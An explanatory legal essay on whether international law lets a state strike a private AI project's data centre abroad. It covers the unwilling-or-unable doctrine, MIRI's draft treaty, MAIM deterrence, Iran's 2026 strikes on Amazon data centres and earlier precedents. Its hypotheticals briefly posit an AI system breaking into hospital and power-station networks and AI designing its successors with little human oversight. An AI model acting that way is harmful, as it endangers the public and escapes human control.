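# The unwilling-or-unable doctrine and strikes on private AI projects abroad

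## What is the unwilling-or-unable doctrine?

The unwilling-or-unable doctrine is the claim that if a private group attacks a state from another country, and the government there will not or cannot stop it, the state may strike the group without that government's consent. Some states have made this claim, mainly against armed groups such as al-Qaeda in Pakistan and the Islamic State in Syria. States and scholars disagree about whether international law contains any such rule.

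A state could make the same claim to justify striking a private AI project. Suppose a company in state H develops and runs a powerful AI system. The government of state V concludes that the system endangers V's people, perhaps because it could break into the networks that run V's hospitals and power stations. V asks H to step in, but H does nothing, either because its government sees no danger or because it cannot make the company obey. Can V lawfully bomb the company's data centre? Here H is the host state (lawyers also write "territorial state"), and V is the threatened state ("victim state" in much of the literature). The company is a non-state actor, meaning any person or group outside government, whether a militia or a firm.

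### The ban on force and its exceptions

V's first obstacle is the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that binds nearly every state. Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and any other force that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is the threat to use it. V could therefore breach the article by announcing that it will bomb the data centre unless H closes it.

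The ban protects H even though V's quarrel is with a company, because V's missiles would land on H's soil. In a footnote to *Unwilling or Unable*, a law-journal article on the doctrine, Deeks (2012) sketches the contrary argument that a state arguably does not infringe the host's territorial integrity or political independence when it strikes a private group and has no designs on the host's borders or government. She does not adopt the argument. She expects that a rule letting states strike private attackers wherever they found them would lead to force where other means would have worked, and to accidental clashes between the two states' armies.

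The ban also exists outside the Charter as customary international law, which is unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as law. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, by twelve votes to three, that US attacks on Nicaraguan ports and patrol boats had breached this customary ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classes the ban as a peremptory norm, which means that states cannot agree to set it aside.

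A state may use force on another's territory on three grounds, the simplest of which is consent. If H invites V to destroy the data centre, or agrees when V asks, V does not need the doctrine. Iraq consented to foreign air strikes on the Islamic State within its borders, and several states that joined the campaign there stayed out of Syria, which had not consented.

Authorisation by the UN Security Council is another legal ground for using force. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace", which can exist before any attack has taken place. It may then order measures without force, such as cutting economic relations and communications (Article 41), or military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). These powers suit the case of a dangerous AI project well, but Article 27 requires nine of the fifteen members to vote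 in favour and lets any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) veto the decision. A party to a dispute must abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member that hosted the AI project could veto enforcement against itself or an ally.

That leaves self-defence, the only ground on which V can act without the agreement of H or the Council. The doctrine is a claim about how far the right of self-defence extends.

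### The conditions of self-defence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means other states may help the one under attack. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report its actions to the Council immediately.

An armed attack is a grave form of force, and lesser force does not give rise to the right of self-defence. A government that helps rebels in a neighbouring country may be using force unlawfully without committing an armed attack, so the neighbour has a legal grievance but no right to strike back. The meaning of "occurs" has also long been disputed. Deeks reports that most states and scholars accept self-defence against an imminent attack, while a minority reads the text to require that the attack has happened.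 Those who accept the wider reading still disagree about what "imminent" means, which matters greatly to V because it fears what the AI system may do next year.

Customary law adds two conditions, necessity and proportionality, which the International Court of Justice treated in 1996 as applying to any use of Article 51. Necessity means that force must be the only adequate means of defence, so a state has to consider diplomacy, sanctions and cutting commercial ties first. Proportionality limits how much force it may then use. Deeks adopts a formula from the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, which allows as much force as it takes to defeat the attack and remove the threat of reasonably foreseeable further attacks, and no more. Under this formula, the response need not match the attack in size, though many people take proportionality to require that. If destroying one building would stop the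 company's system, V could not go on to wreck H's electricity grid. Deeks adds that the response must come reasonably soon after the attack.

V decides for itself whether it has suffered an armed attack and whether force is necessary, without prior approval from a court or council. Other states judge that decision afterwards, and V's duty to report its justification in writing gives them a basis for doing so.

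### The gap that the doctrine fills

When one state attacks another, the territory that the defender wants to strike belongs to the attacker, but after a private attack it belongs to someone else. The company in the example is not an organ of H, and H has attacked nobody, yet any strike on the company is also a strike on H.

For much of the Charter's history, the prevailing answer depended on attribution, the rules for when private conduct counts as a state's. If H had sent the attackers or controlled their operation, V could treat the attack as H's own and respond with force in H. If H had merely failed to stop them, it might have breached its duty of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to keep its territory from being used to harm others. V could then demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make H comply with its obligations, but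 it could not use force. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, describe the doctrine as a dramatic shift away from this position, because a failure that used to justify only countermeasures can now justify force.

Under the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state actor may use force in self-defence against that actor on another state's territory, without the other state's consent, if the other state is unwilling or unable to end the threat. This wording follows *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016), a survey of government positions. The survey also quotes a version that the Dutch government gave its parliament in 2015, which has three requirements: the group must have carried out an armed attack, it must have used the other state's territory to do so, and that state must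 be unable or unwilling to end the group's activities.

Deeks treats the test as part of the requirement of necessity. A state attacked by a private group must first decide whether the attack calls for force at all, and then assess conditions in the country the attack came from. If the government there is willing and able to deal with the group, foreign force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful, and that government is expected to act. If it is unwilling or unable, the threatened state may use whatever force is necessary and proportionate to suppress the threat. The test is met even when a weak government is doing its best to stop the group, just as it is when a hostile government shelters the attackers.

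Seen this way, the doctrine looks like a restraint, and the legal scholar Noam Lubell defends it as one. He calls it an additional limit within necessity and denies that it widens the right of self-defence. Brunnée and Toope, who quote him, agree that the question belongs under necessity, but they object that the test is too vague for anyone to review and that it implicitly drops the requirement of attribution. The doctrine can be correctly described as a limit or as an expansion, depending on the starting assumption. Someone who already accepts that V may defend itself against a private attacker across a border will see a rule that sometimes stops V from using force, while someone who thinks H's territory is off limits unless H was behind the attack will see a new permission to use force. The South African jurist Dire Tladi takes the second view. Marxsen and Peters report in *Self-Defence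 against Non-State Actors*, where three scholars reach three different answers, that he concludes self-defence against an "innocent" state is unlawful.

Deeks considers other rules that could have filled the gap. One would permit force only where the host state helped the attackers, but she thinks states under attack would simply ignore it. Another would permit force only where the host had failed to exercise due diligence, perhaps with compensation for the damage. She finds this more reasonable, but it would leave the threatened state defenceless against a group that a well-meaning but weak government could not control. The choice of rule would matter in the AI case if, for example, H passed sensible laws and sent inspectors, but the company deceived them. V could not strike under a due-diligence rule, because H would have done its duty, but it might be free to do so under the unwilling-or-unable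 doctrine, because H would be unable to stop the company, if the other conditions hold.

Those other conditions matter more than the doctrine's name suggests. Deeks assumes for the purposes of her article that a non-state actor has already committed an armed attack, one grave enough that everyone would recognise it as such if a state had carried it out, and is about to commit more. That assumption is fair in a study of terrorism, but with an AI project it may itself be in dispute. The doctrine does not settle that dispute, because a government's failure to regulate a company is not an attack by the company.

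### How a customary rule forms

Article 51 does not use the words "unwilling" or "unable", and it does not specify who must have committed the armed attack. Supporters of the doctrine therefore rely heavily on custom, as shown by what states have done and said since 1945.

The International Law Commission is the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law. Its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require two elements for a customary rule to exist, each shown by its own evidence. The first is a general practice among states, which must be widespread, representative and consistent but need not be old. The second is *opinio juris*, which means that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not merely out of habit, courtesy or convenience.

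State practice includes diplomatic letters and votes on resolutions as well as military operations. What companies do does not count, however powerful they are, although it may help explain what states do. Silence can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Interpreting silence is a lasting problem for the doctrine, because when a state bombs a militia abroad and a hundred governments make no comment, they may agree with its legal claim, dislike the militia, or want to avoid a quarrel with the state that did the bombing.

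Inconsistency also weakens the evidence. Chachko and Deeks found that some states had invoked the test in their own defence and then criticised others for relying on it. They classified each state by the closest it had ever come to endorsing the test, which is a generous way to count support. The International Law Commission would allow practice that varies to be given less weight.

A state that clearly and persistently objected to a customary rule while it was forming can remain exempt from it for as long as it maintains the objection. Even if the doctrine became custom, V would therefore have to check whether H had objected in this way before relying on it against H. Court decisions and scholarly writings are only subsidiary means of identifying custom, and a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself.

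### Resorting to force and conduct in war

The unwilling-or-unable doctrine belongs entirely to *jus ad bellum*, the body of law that governs whether a state may resort to force at all. The ICRC prefers the term *jus contra bellum*, law against war, because the modern rule prohibits force. A separate body of law, *jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists and protects people who take no part in the fighting.

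The ICRC insists on keeping the law on when states may use force separate from humanitarian law, partly for practical reasons. Warring states rarely agree on who the aggressor is, and civilians need protection whichever side their government is on. V's pilots would have to obey humanitarian law even if V had the right to strike. A night raid on an empty data centre that caused no casualties would still be unlawful if V had no such right.

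Both bodies of law use the words "necessity" and "proportionality", but in different senses that are easy to confuse. *Can "jus ad bellum" override "jus in bello"?*, an article in the ICRC's journal, finds that academic writing and court judgments have confused them. In humanitarian law, proportionality weighs the civilian harm expected from a particular attack against its military advantage. Under the doctrine, it concerns whether the whole operation exceeds what self-defence requires.

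### What a strike would have to pass

Without H's consent or Security Council authorisation to use force, V's case for bombing the data centre fails if the answer to any of four questions is no.

1. Is the doctrine law? If it is not, V would have to show that H itself was behind the company's conduct.
2. Was there an armed attack? V would have to point to something that the company or its AI system did, or was about to do, that was comparable in gravity to a military assault.
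3. Is H unwilling or unable to end the threat? H may simply disagree with V about whether the project is dangerous.
4. Is force necessary and proportionate? V would have to show that nothing short of force would work, that a strike would actually stop the system, and that it would do no more damage than the defence required.

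## Who has called for or carried out strikes on private computing abroad?

Since 2023, some writers who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction have argued that governments should be ready to destroy data centres in other countries. Iran struck private data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but as a party to a war and not because it feared what an AI system might do. The writers and Iran gave several grounds for force, including a treaty, pre-emptive self-defence and the complicity of the host states, but none of these is the unwilling-or-unable doctrine itself.

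### The 2023 TIME article and Osirak

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In TIME magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models. He wanted governments to track the specialised chips these runs need. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them anyway, he argued, allied states should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike and should say openly that they would run some risk of nuclear war to do so.

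Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from the other country's retaliation. He said the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its host country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. They should also announce this policy well in advance, because in his view both world wars began when states failed to make clear what they would fight over.

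He conceded to his critics that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the states that sign them, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. Without that strike, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

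Osirak may support him on strategy, but it is a poor legal precedent. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected the claim. In Resolution 487 it strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The reactor also belonged to the Iraqi government, so the case did not raise the question of whether Iraq could control a private operator.

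Yudkowsky denied that he had called for violence, on the grounds that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He argued that police may use force to enforce any law, and that enforcing a treaty may take sanctions or war. This defence works only if the strike would be lawful, and he named no rule that would make it lawful against a state that had not signed the treaty. The public warning has the same weakness, because Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force.

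### Article XII of the draft treaty

Two years later Yudkowsky offered a legal ground in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, it will kill everyone. The treaty would ban the development of ASI, and Article XII provides for "Protective Actions" against those who try. That November, MIRI's governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which adds a commentary and a list of precedents to each article.

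Article XII begins with self-defence. The parties recognise that developing ASI "anywhere on earth" would threaten all of them, recall the right of self-defence under Article 51, and add that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. A party may then act against any "State or other actor", whether or not the state concerned has joined. A company is an "other actor", so the article reaches private AI projects directly. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military action to destroy hardware or disable facilities. Several conditions apply:

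- The acting state needs credible evidence that the target is developing or deploying ASI in breach of the treaty, or is about to.
- Force should be a last resort. Outside emergencies, the state should first try other means, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, must spare civilians where practical, and must not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.
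- The state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
- It must stop once the treaty body certifies that the activity has ceased, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or once the state itself decides that the threat has abated.
- The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

The exception for emergencies could excuse a state from most of the earlier steps, because the article justifies pre-emption on the grounds that ASI threats move fast. The review is also weaker than it looks, since the Executive Council in the November version starts with only the United States and China as members, and either would hold one of the two seats reviewing its own strike. The earlier version, in the book, is nearly identical but also requires the Council to report its findings to a conference of all the parties.

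Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both already public, took about four and five times that much. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A project that broke one of these limits could face a Protective Action only if it also aimed at ASI. But as they note, many AI laboratories openly state that aim, so an ordinary commercial developer could meet both conditions.

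Article XII's list of earlier steps does not include a request to the host government, so V could impose sanctions, appeal to the Security Council and then bomb the data centre without asking H to act. Under the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, V would first have to consider whether H was willing and able to deal with the company. The word "necessary" might still oblige V to let a willing and capable H act first, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

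In the November version, Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, its sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. None of these shows that a state may lawfully strike a private project abroad. Chapter VII empowers the Council, not states acting alone. The attacks show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that other states accept it as lawful. All the targets were government programmes, and the list omits Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

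### What a treaty can do to states outside it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. If H has not joined, Article XII does not oblige it to close the company's data centre, and V's allies cannot sign away H's protection under Article 2(4). Article XII also commits the parties not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression and not to retaliate. That promise binds only the parties, so H and any of its allies outside the treaty could still call the strike aggression and respond to it.

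V also could not plead Article XII as an excuse for breaching Article 2(4) of the Charter, because under Article 103 members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other agreement. The drafters could reply that they are only describing the self-defence that the Charter already preserves, not creating an exception. This reading avoids the conflict, but it leaves V's legal position against H the same as it would be without the treaty. The parties have agreed among themselves that building ASI is a "threat", but Article 51 requires an armed attack.

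If H has joined, however, it has consented in advance to strikes on its territory. Members of the African Union similarly accept, in its founding treaty, that the Union may intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's members decide on intervention together, whereas Article XII lets one party act on its own judgement. If H's government objected on the day of the strike, lawyers would dispute whether its earlier consent still counted.

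Scher and colleagues also try to keep constraining states that withdraw. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. As precedent, they cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council imposed those sanctions under its UN Charter powers, which did not depend on North Korea's membership of that treaty.

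Yudkowsky and Soares expect few states to stay outside the treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that a government that understood the danger would join out of fear for its own survival, and that a coalition of major powers could deter a leader who did not. They accept that military force may be required against a state that presses ahead, and cite the June 2025 strike on Iran as precedent. If nearly every state joined, the treaty might become evidence that the customary rule on force was changing. But a state that kept objecting, which is the kind the drafters most need to reach, would have a strong case that the change did not bind it.

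### Sabotage between rival states

Another influential proposal does not depend on a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. They therefore expect each power to threaten to sabotage the other's project, much as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation.

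The threats would escalate in steps, from espionage to covertly degrading the rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical strikes on data centres would come next, though the paper describes these as probably unnecessary, followed by wider war. To limit the harm, the paper recommends that states agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Its argument is entirely strategic and cites no legal rule that would permit the attacks.

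They treat rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, separately. These may be too unpredictable to deter, so they aim to deny them the technology. States would license and track advanced chips, protect the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and make AI companies build safeguards against misuse. An undeclared data centre spotted by satellite would become a target for inspection, and a firm caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on further supplies.

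The company in H is neither a terrorist group nor a rival state, yet it may own the data centre that V wants to destroy. Under MAIM, V would treat the project as H's own and direct its threats at H. If H were backing the company's bid for dominance, V's complaint would be against H, and V would not need the doctrine. If H could not control the company, threatening H would achieve little.

Critics have mostly attacked MAIM as strategy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the main objections and answers them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that states could attack too early on poor intelligence. They also doubted that the threat would deter, because a state would lose its programme whether it halted the work itself or was sabotaged. Peter Wildeford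 and Oscar Delaney questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also said that sabotage may be hard to trace and retaliation less reliable than in nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's November draft, argued that once AI systems were designing their own successors, the final stage might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

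Two of these objections bear directly on self-defence. If intelligence about a foreign project is poor, V will struggle to show that it faced an attack. If rivals can catch up within months, V will struggle to show that only force would protect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state racing for total dominance is the one acting coercively, and sabotage preserves a balance of power. They argue that the race itself creates the danger of early or mistaken attacks, and that most projections put the final stage at months to years. They admit that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", but they expect norms to adapt, noting that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

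As a legal argument, this reply assumes what it needs to prove. The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression starts from a state's use of armed force, and a state that seeks overwhelming power through research has not yet used any. Predicting that norms will change does not show that they have. The argument is weaker still when a private company develops the AI without its government's support, because that government is then not bidding for dominance. The fear of losing control still applies, however. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a state's allies would have reason for alarm if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. That reason holds whether a government or a company runs the project.

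### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran has carried out strikes on private data centres abroad. After the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at targets in neighbouring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, starting fires and cutting power. Firefighting caused further damage. A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that landed nearby. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps that ran on Amazon's servers.

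*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American technology firms, which they accused of supporting the war. Days later Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other companies. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports both threats, and the Guards' claim in July that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central facility in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini authorities confirmed that attack. Amazon's centres in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*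 (2026).

Iranian state television said that the Guards had struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran did not object to any AI system that Amazon was building. Just Security's analysts found no public evidence that any military had used the sites, and American rules generally require contractors to keep Defense Department data inside the United States or on the department's own premises. The analysts add that an attacker must establish that a building is a military target before striking it, and may not strike to find out. Under the law governing conduct in war, a data centre loses its civilian protection only if it contributes, or will contribute, to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A centre that trains a commercial model for civilian use would keep that protection, however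 dangerous V thinks the model is.

The same analysis concludes that Iran started an international armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombing targets there that were not American bases. Likewise, V would probably enter an armed conflict with H if it bombed a data centre on H's soil, even if it said its quarrel was only with the company.

### How states and lawyers answered Iran

Iran justified its strikes on the Gulf states as self-defence. In letters reported by Eghtesad Online (2026), its UN ambassador said Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait had let the United States attack Iran from their territory. He cited the old principle that a state may not let its territory be used to harm others, and Article 3(f) of the Definition of Aggression, under which a state commits aggression if it puts its territory at another state's disposal and allows that state to launch aggression from it. The report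 did not list the UAE, where the drones had hit two data centres, among those states. But in an April letter seen by The National (2026), Iran demanded compensation from the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Jordan.

The Gulf states rejected Iran's justification. The UAE had announced in January that it would not let anyone use its territory, waters or airspace for hostile action against Iran. In a joint letter to the UN, reported by GDN Online, the Gulf Cooperation Council called Iran's use of Article 51 arbitrary and said its members had given explicit assurances that attacks would not come from their soil.

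On 11 March the Security Council determined in *Resolution 2817* (2026) that Iran's attacks on the six Gulf states and Jordan breached international law, and demanded that they stop. It also affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's "armed attacks". Thirteen members voted in favour, while China and Russia abstained because the text did not address the American and Israeli strikes, AFP (2026) reported. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council. The resolution covers the whole campaign and does not mention data centres, so it leaves open how the Council would treat a single strike on one building. But it illustrates the risk that, if V's claim of self-defence fails, its strike may itself be an armed attack that entitles H and its allies to respond with force. Britain had announced on 1 March that it would help intercept drones and missiles in collective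 self-defence of states in the region.

Most of the lawyers cited here also rejected Iran's claim as it applied to the Gulf states. Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026) reports Marko Milanovic's argument that strikes on American military assets in third countries were not necessary and proportionate, because the United States had largely not used those bases to attack Iran. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, accepted that Iran could defend itself against the United States and Israel, but found that its strikes on civilian infrastructure in the Gulf "manifestly exceed" that right. Opinio Juris' two-part *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) left more room for Iran's argument, saying the answer depends on how the bases were used and what the host governments did. The second part adds that a host falls under Article 3(f) only if the other state actually uses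 the host's territory to attack. Even on that reading, a government's permission for attacks from an air base would not by itself make an Amazon building a lawful target.

Iran's argument resembles the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, since both start from a government's duty not to let others use its territory to cause harm. But Iran was fighting the United States and Israel, not a private group, and it accused the Gulf governments of taking part in aggression. It did not claim that they had failed to control Amazon, or that Amazon had attacked Iran. The United States and Israel did not need the doctrine for their strikes in Tehran either, because they were already fighting Iran. The Gulf war is therefore a precedent for attacking private data centres in third countries, but not for invoking the doctrine against an AI project.

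## How did states come to use the doctrine in Pakistan and Syria?

Iran accused the Gulf governments of joining an attack on it. The governments that developed the unwilling-or-unable doctrine made the weaker accusation that another state had failed to stop an armed group from using its territory to attack them. States first made this argument about enemy troops sheltering in neutral countries. They later used it to justify raids on guerrilla bases, the killing of individual terrorists, and a bombing campaign in Syria.

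### Neutral countries and the *Caroline*

Deeks traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between countries at war and countries that stay out. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a warring state may not move troops or munitions across neutral territory, and the neutral state must not allow it to. A neutral state that tries its best to prevent this and fails has kept its obligations, but one warring state then has a refuge from the other. Writers on the law of war concluded that the other state could attack its enemy on neutral soil. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued as early as 1758 that a state could pursue its beaten enemies into a neighbour's territory if the neighbour let them lie in wait there for a fresh attack. The rule appears in American, British and Canadian military manuals, but in no treaty.

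The *San Remo Manual*, which a group of experts drew up in 1995 for war at sea, sets the most conditions. The threatened side must notify the neutral state and give it a reasonable time to act. It may then use only as much force as it strictly needs, and only against a serious and immediate threat that it has no other feasible and timely way to counter.

States came to apply the same reasoning to private groups. The best-known early case is that of the *Caroline*, a steamer that rebels against British rule in Canada used in 1837 to cross the Niagara River from the American side. The British lieutenant governor complained to the governor of New York and received no reply. British troops then crossed into the United States and burned the ship, killing two Americans. Britain argued that the United States was unable or unwilling to stop the rebels. The Americans answered that they had a law against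 such expeditions and were trying to enforce it.

US Secretary of State Daniel Webster held that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Lawyers still quote these words as the test of an imminent attack, though Oakley (2020) thinks lawyers rely on them too heavily and have turned imminence into a precondition for any defensive force.

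Britain sent Lord Ashburton to Washington in 1842 to settle this and other disputes. He accepted Webster's standard and argued that Britain had met it. He compared Britain's position to being attacked by a man who stands on ground you have no right to enter but whose weapon is long enough to reach you, and asked how long you must wait for the authorities there to help. He argued that Britain could act once it had complained without effect and saw no prospect of relief. He also regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at once. That September, The Spectator reported that the correspondence had led to a compromise on the question.

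John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, cited the affair in 2007 as a precedent for fighting al-Qaeda. In his view, the two governments disagreed about the facts but accepted the same principle. But the raid took place more than a century before the UN Charter banned force. An earlier legal adviser, John Stevenson, acknowledged this difficulty in 1970 when he defended American operations against North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces in Cambodia. He told the New York City Bar Association that incidents from before 1945 could not by themselves establish the present law, and that they supported acting on a neutral's territory only if the action also met the Charter's standards.

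### Guerrilla bases, 1980 to 2002

South Africa told the Security Council in April 1980 that it had "no alternative but to take protective action" against fighters of SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, who had bases in Zambia. In July 1981 Israel's ambassador defended operations against the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon by telling the Council that a state may take "all necessary measures in its own defence" if another state is unwilling or unable to prevent attacks from its territory. Turkey made the same argument in 1996 about the PKK, a Kurdish armed group in northern Iraq. Baghdad had lost control of the region in 1991, and Turkey said it could find no legitimate authority there to hold responsible. In September 2002 Vladimir Putin complained about enclaves whose governments were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat", and named Georgia's Pankisi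 Gorge, which Russia described as a refuge for Chechen rebels.

Terranova counts the South African, Israeli and Turkish statements as explicit or implicit uses of the doctrine in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. South Africa's is the weakest example, because its letter said that Zambia had allowed SWAPO to set up sanctuaries and did not mention inability. Other states' reactions are hard to read as legal opinions. States repeatedly condemned South Africa's raids on its neighbours, but several scholars whom Deeks cites attribute this to apartheid and South Africa's illegal hold on Namibia. The United States said in 1995 that Turkey had a right in principle to attack the PKK in Iraq, yet it criticised Russia's bombing in Georgia. Deeks presumes that the United States accepted the test but objected to how Russia had applied it.

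The United States had already used the argument against al-Qaeda. In August 1998, after the group bombed the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam and killed more than 200 people, US missiles hit training camps in Afghanistan and a privately owned pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. Washington told the Security Council that it had acted only after "repeated efforts" to persuade Sudan and the Taliban to shut down al-Qaeda's activities. American officials said the factory was making a nerve gas ingredient, but its owner denied it.

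The Khartoum strike is the case in this history closest to an attack on a private industrial project. It shows how much can depend on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The United States struck the factory in response to the embassy bombings because it linked the factory to the group that had carried them out. It did not claim that making a chemical was an armed attack.

Al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. The Taliban government refused to hand over the group's leaders, and the United States went to war against both. Bellinger later argued that a state that has been attacked has no good alternative to force if it knows where the planners are and the government there will not act. Pakistan was a harder case because its government was an American partner and was fighting some of the militants.

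### Drones over Pakistan

After 2001, al-Qaeda's surviving leaders and the Haqqani network, an insurgent group that attacked American forces in Afghanistan, sheltered in Pakistan. The CIA began attacking them with armed drones in 2004. Deeks cites press reports from October 2010 of a White House assessment that Pakistan was "unwilling to take action against al Qaeda and like-minded terrorists" and that its army was short of resources. The US government thus considered Pakistan unwilling or unable to act, depending on the group and the place.

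Barack Obama adopted the test before he took office. In August 2007, as a presidential candidate, he said he would act against al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan if the United States had good intelligence and President Pervez Musharraf would not act. He later used the doctrine's own words, saying the United States should strike if Pakistan was "unwilling or unable" to do so. According to a *Guardian* report that Deeks cites, American officials told Pakistan "over and over again" that they would stop the drone strikes if Pakistan took out the targets itself.

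Pakistan's parliament condemned the strikes in May 2011 as violations of international law, and in 2013 its foreign ministry told a UN investigator that they were counterproductive and breached Pakistan's sovereignty. But Pakistan's leaders had privately agreed to some of them. Musharraf, who left office in 2008, admitted in 2013 that his government had approved strikes on a few occasions.

Secret consent undermines the drone campaign as a precedent, because a strike that Pakistan agreed to is not evidence that states accept the doctrine. If Pakistan withdrew its agreement, later strikes needed another legal basis, but outsiders cannot tell when that happened. Governments also have reasons to keep such agreements quiet. Deeks notes that consent-based operations rarely make headlines, partly because no host government complains. She thinks a threatened state should preferably get express consent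 from a head of state or an official of similar rank. A president's private approval could meet that standard even while parliament objected.

### The bin Laden raid

On 2 May 2011 American special forces flew into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden in a house in Abbottabad. Pakistan protested against an "unauthorized unilateral action". Eight days later the *Guardian* reported that the two governments had secretly agreed to such a mission ten years earlier. If that was true, Pakistan's consent made the raid lawful, but neither government made that argument, and the United States relied on the doctrine instead.

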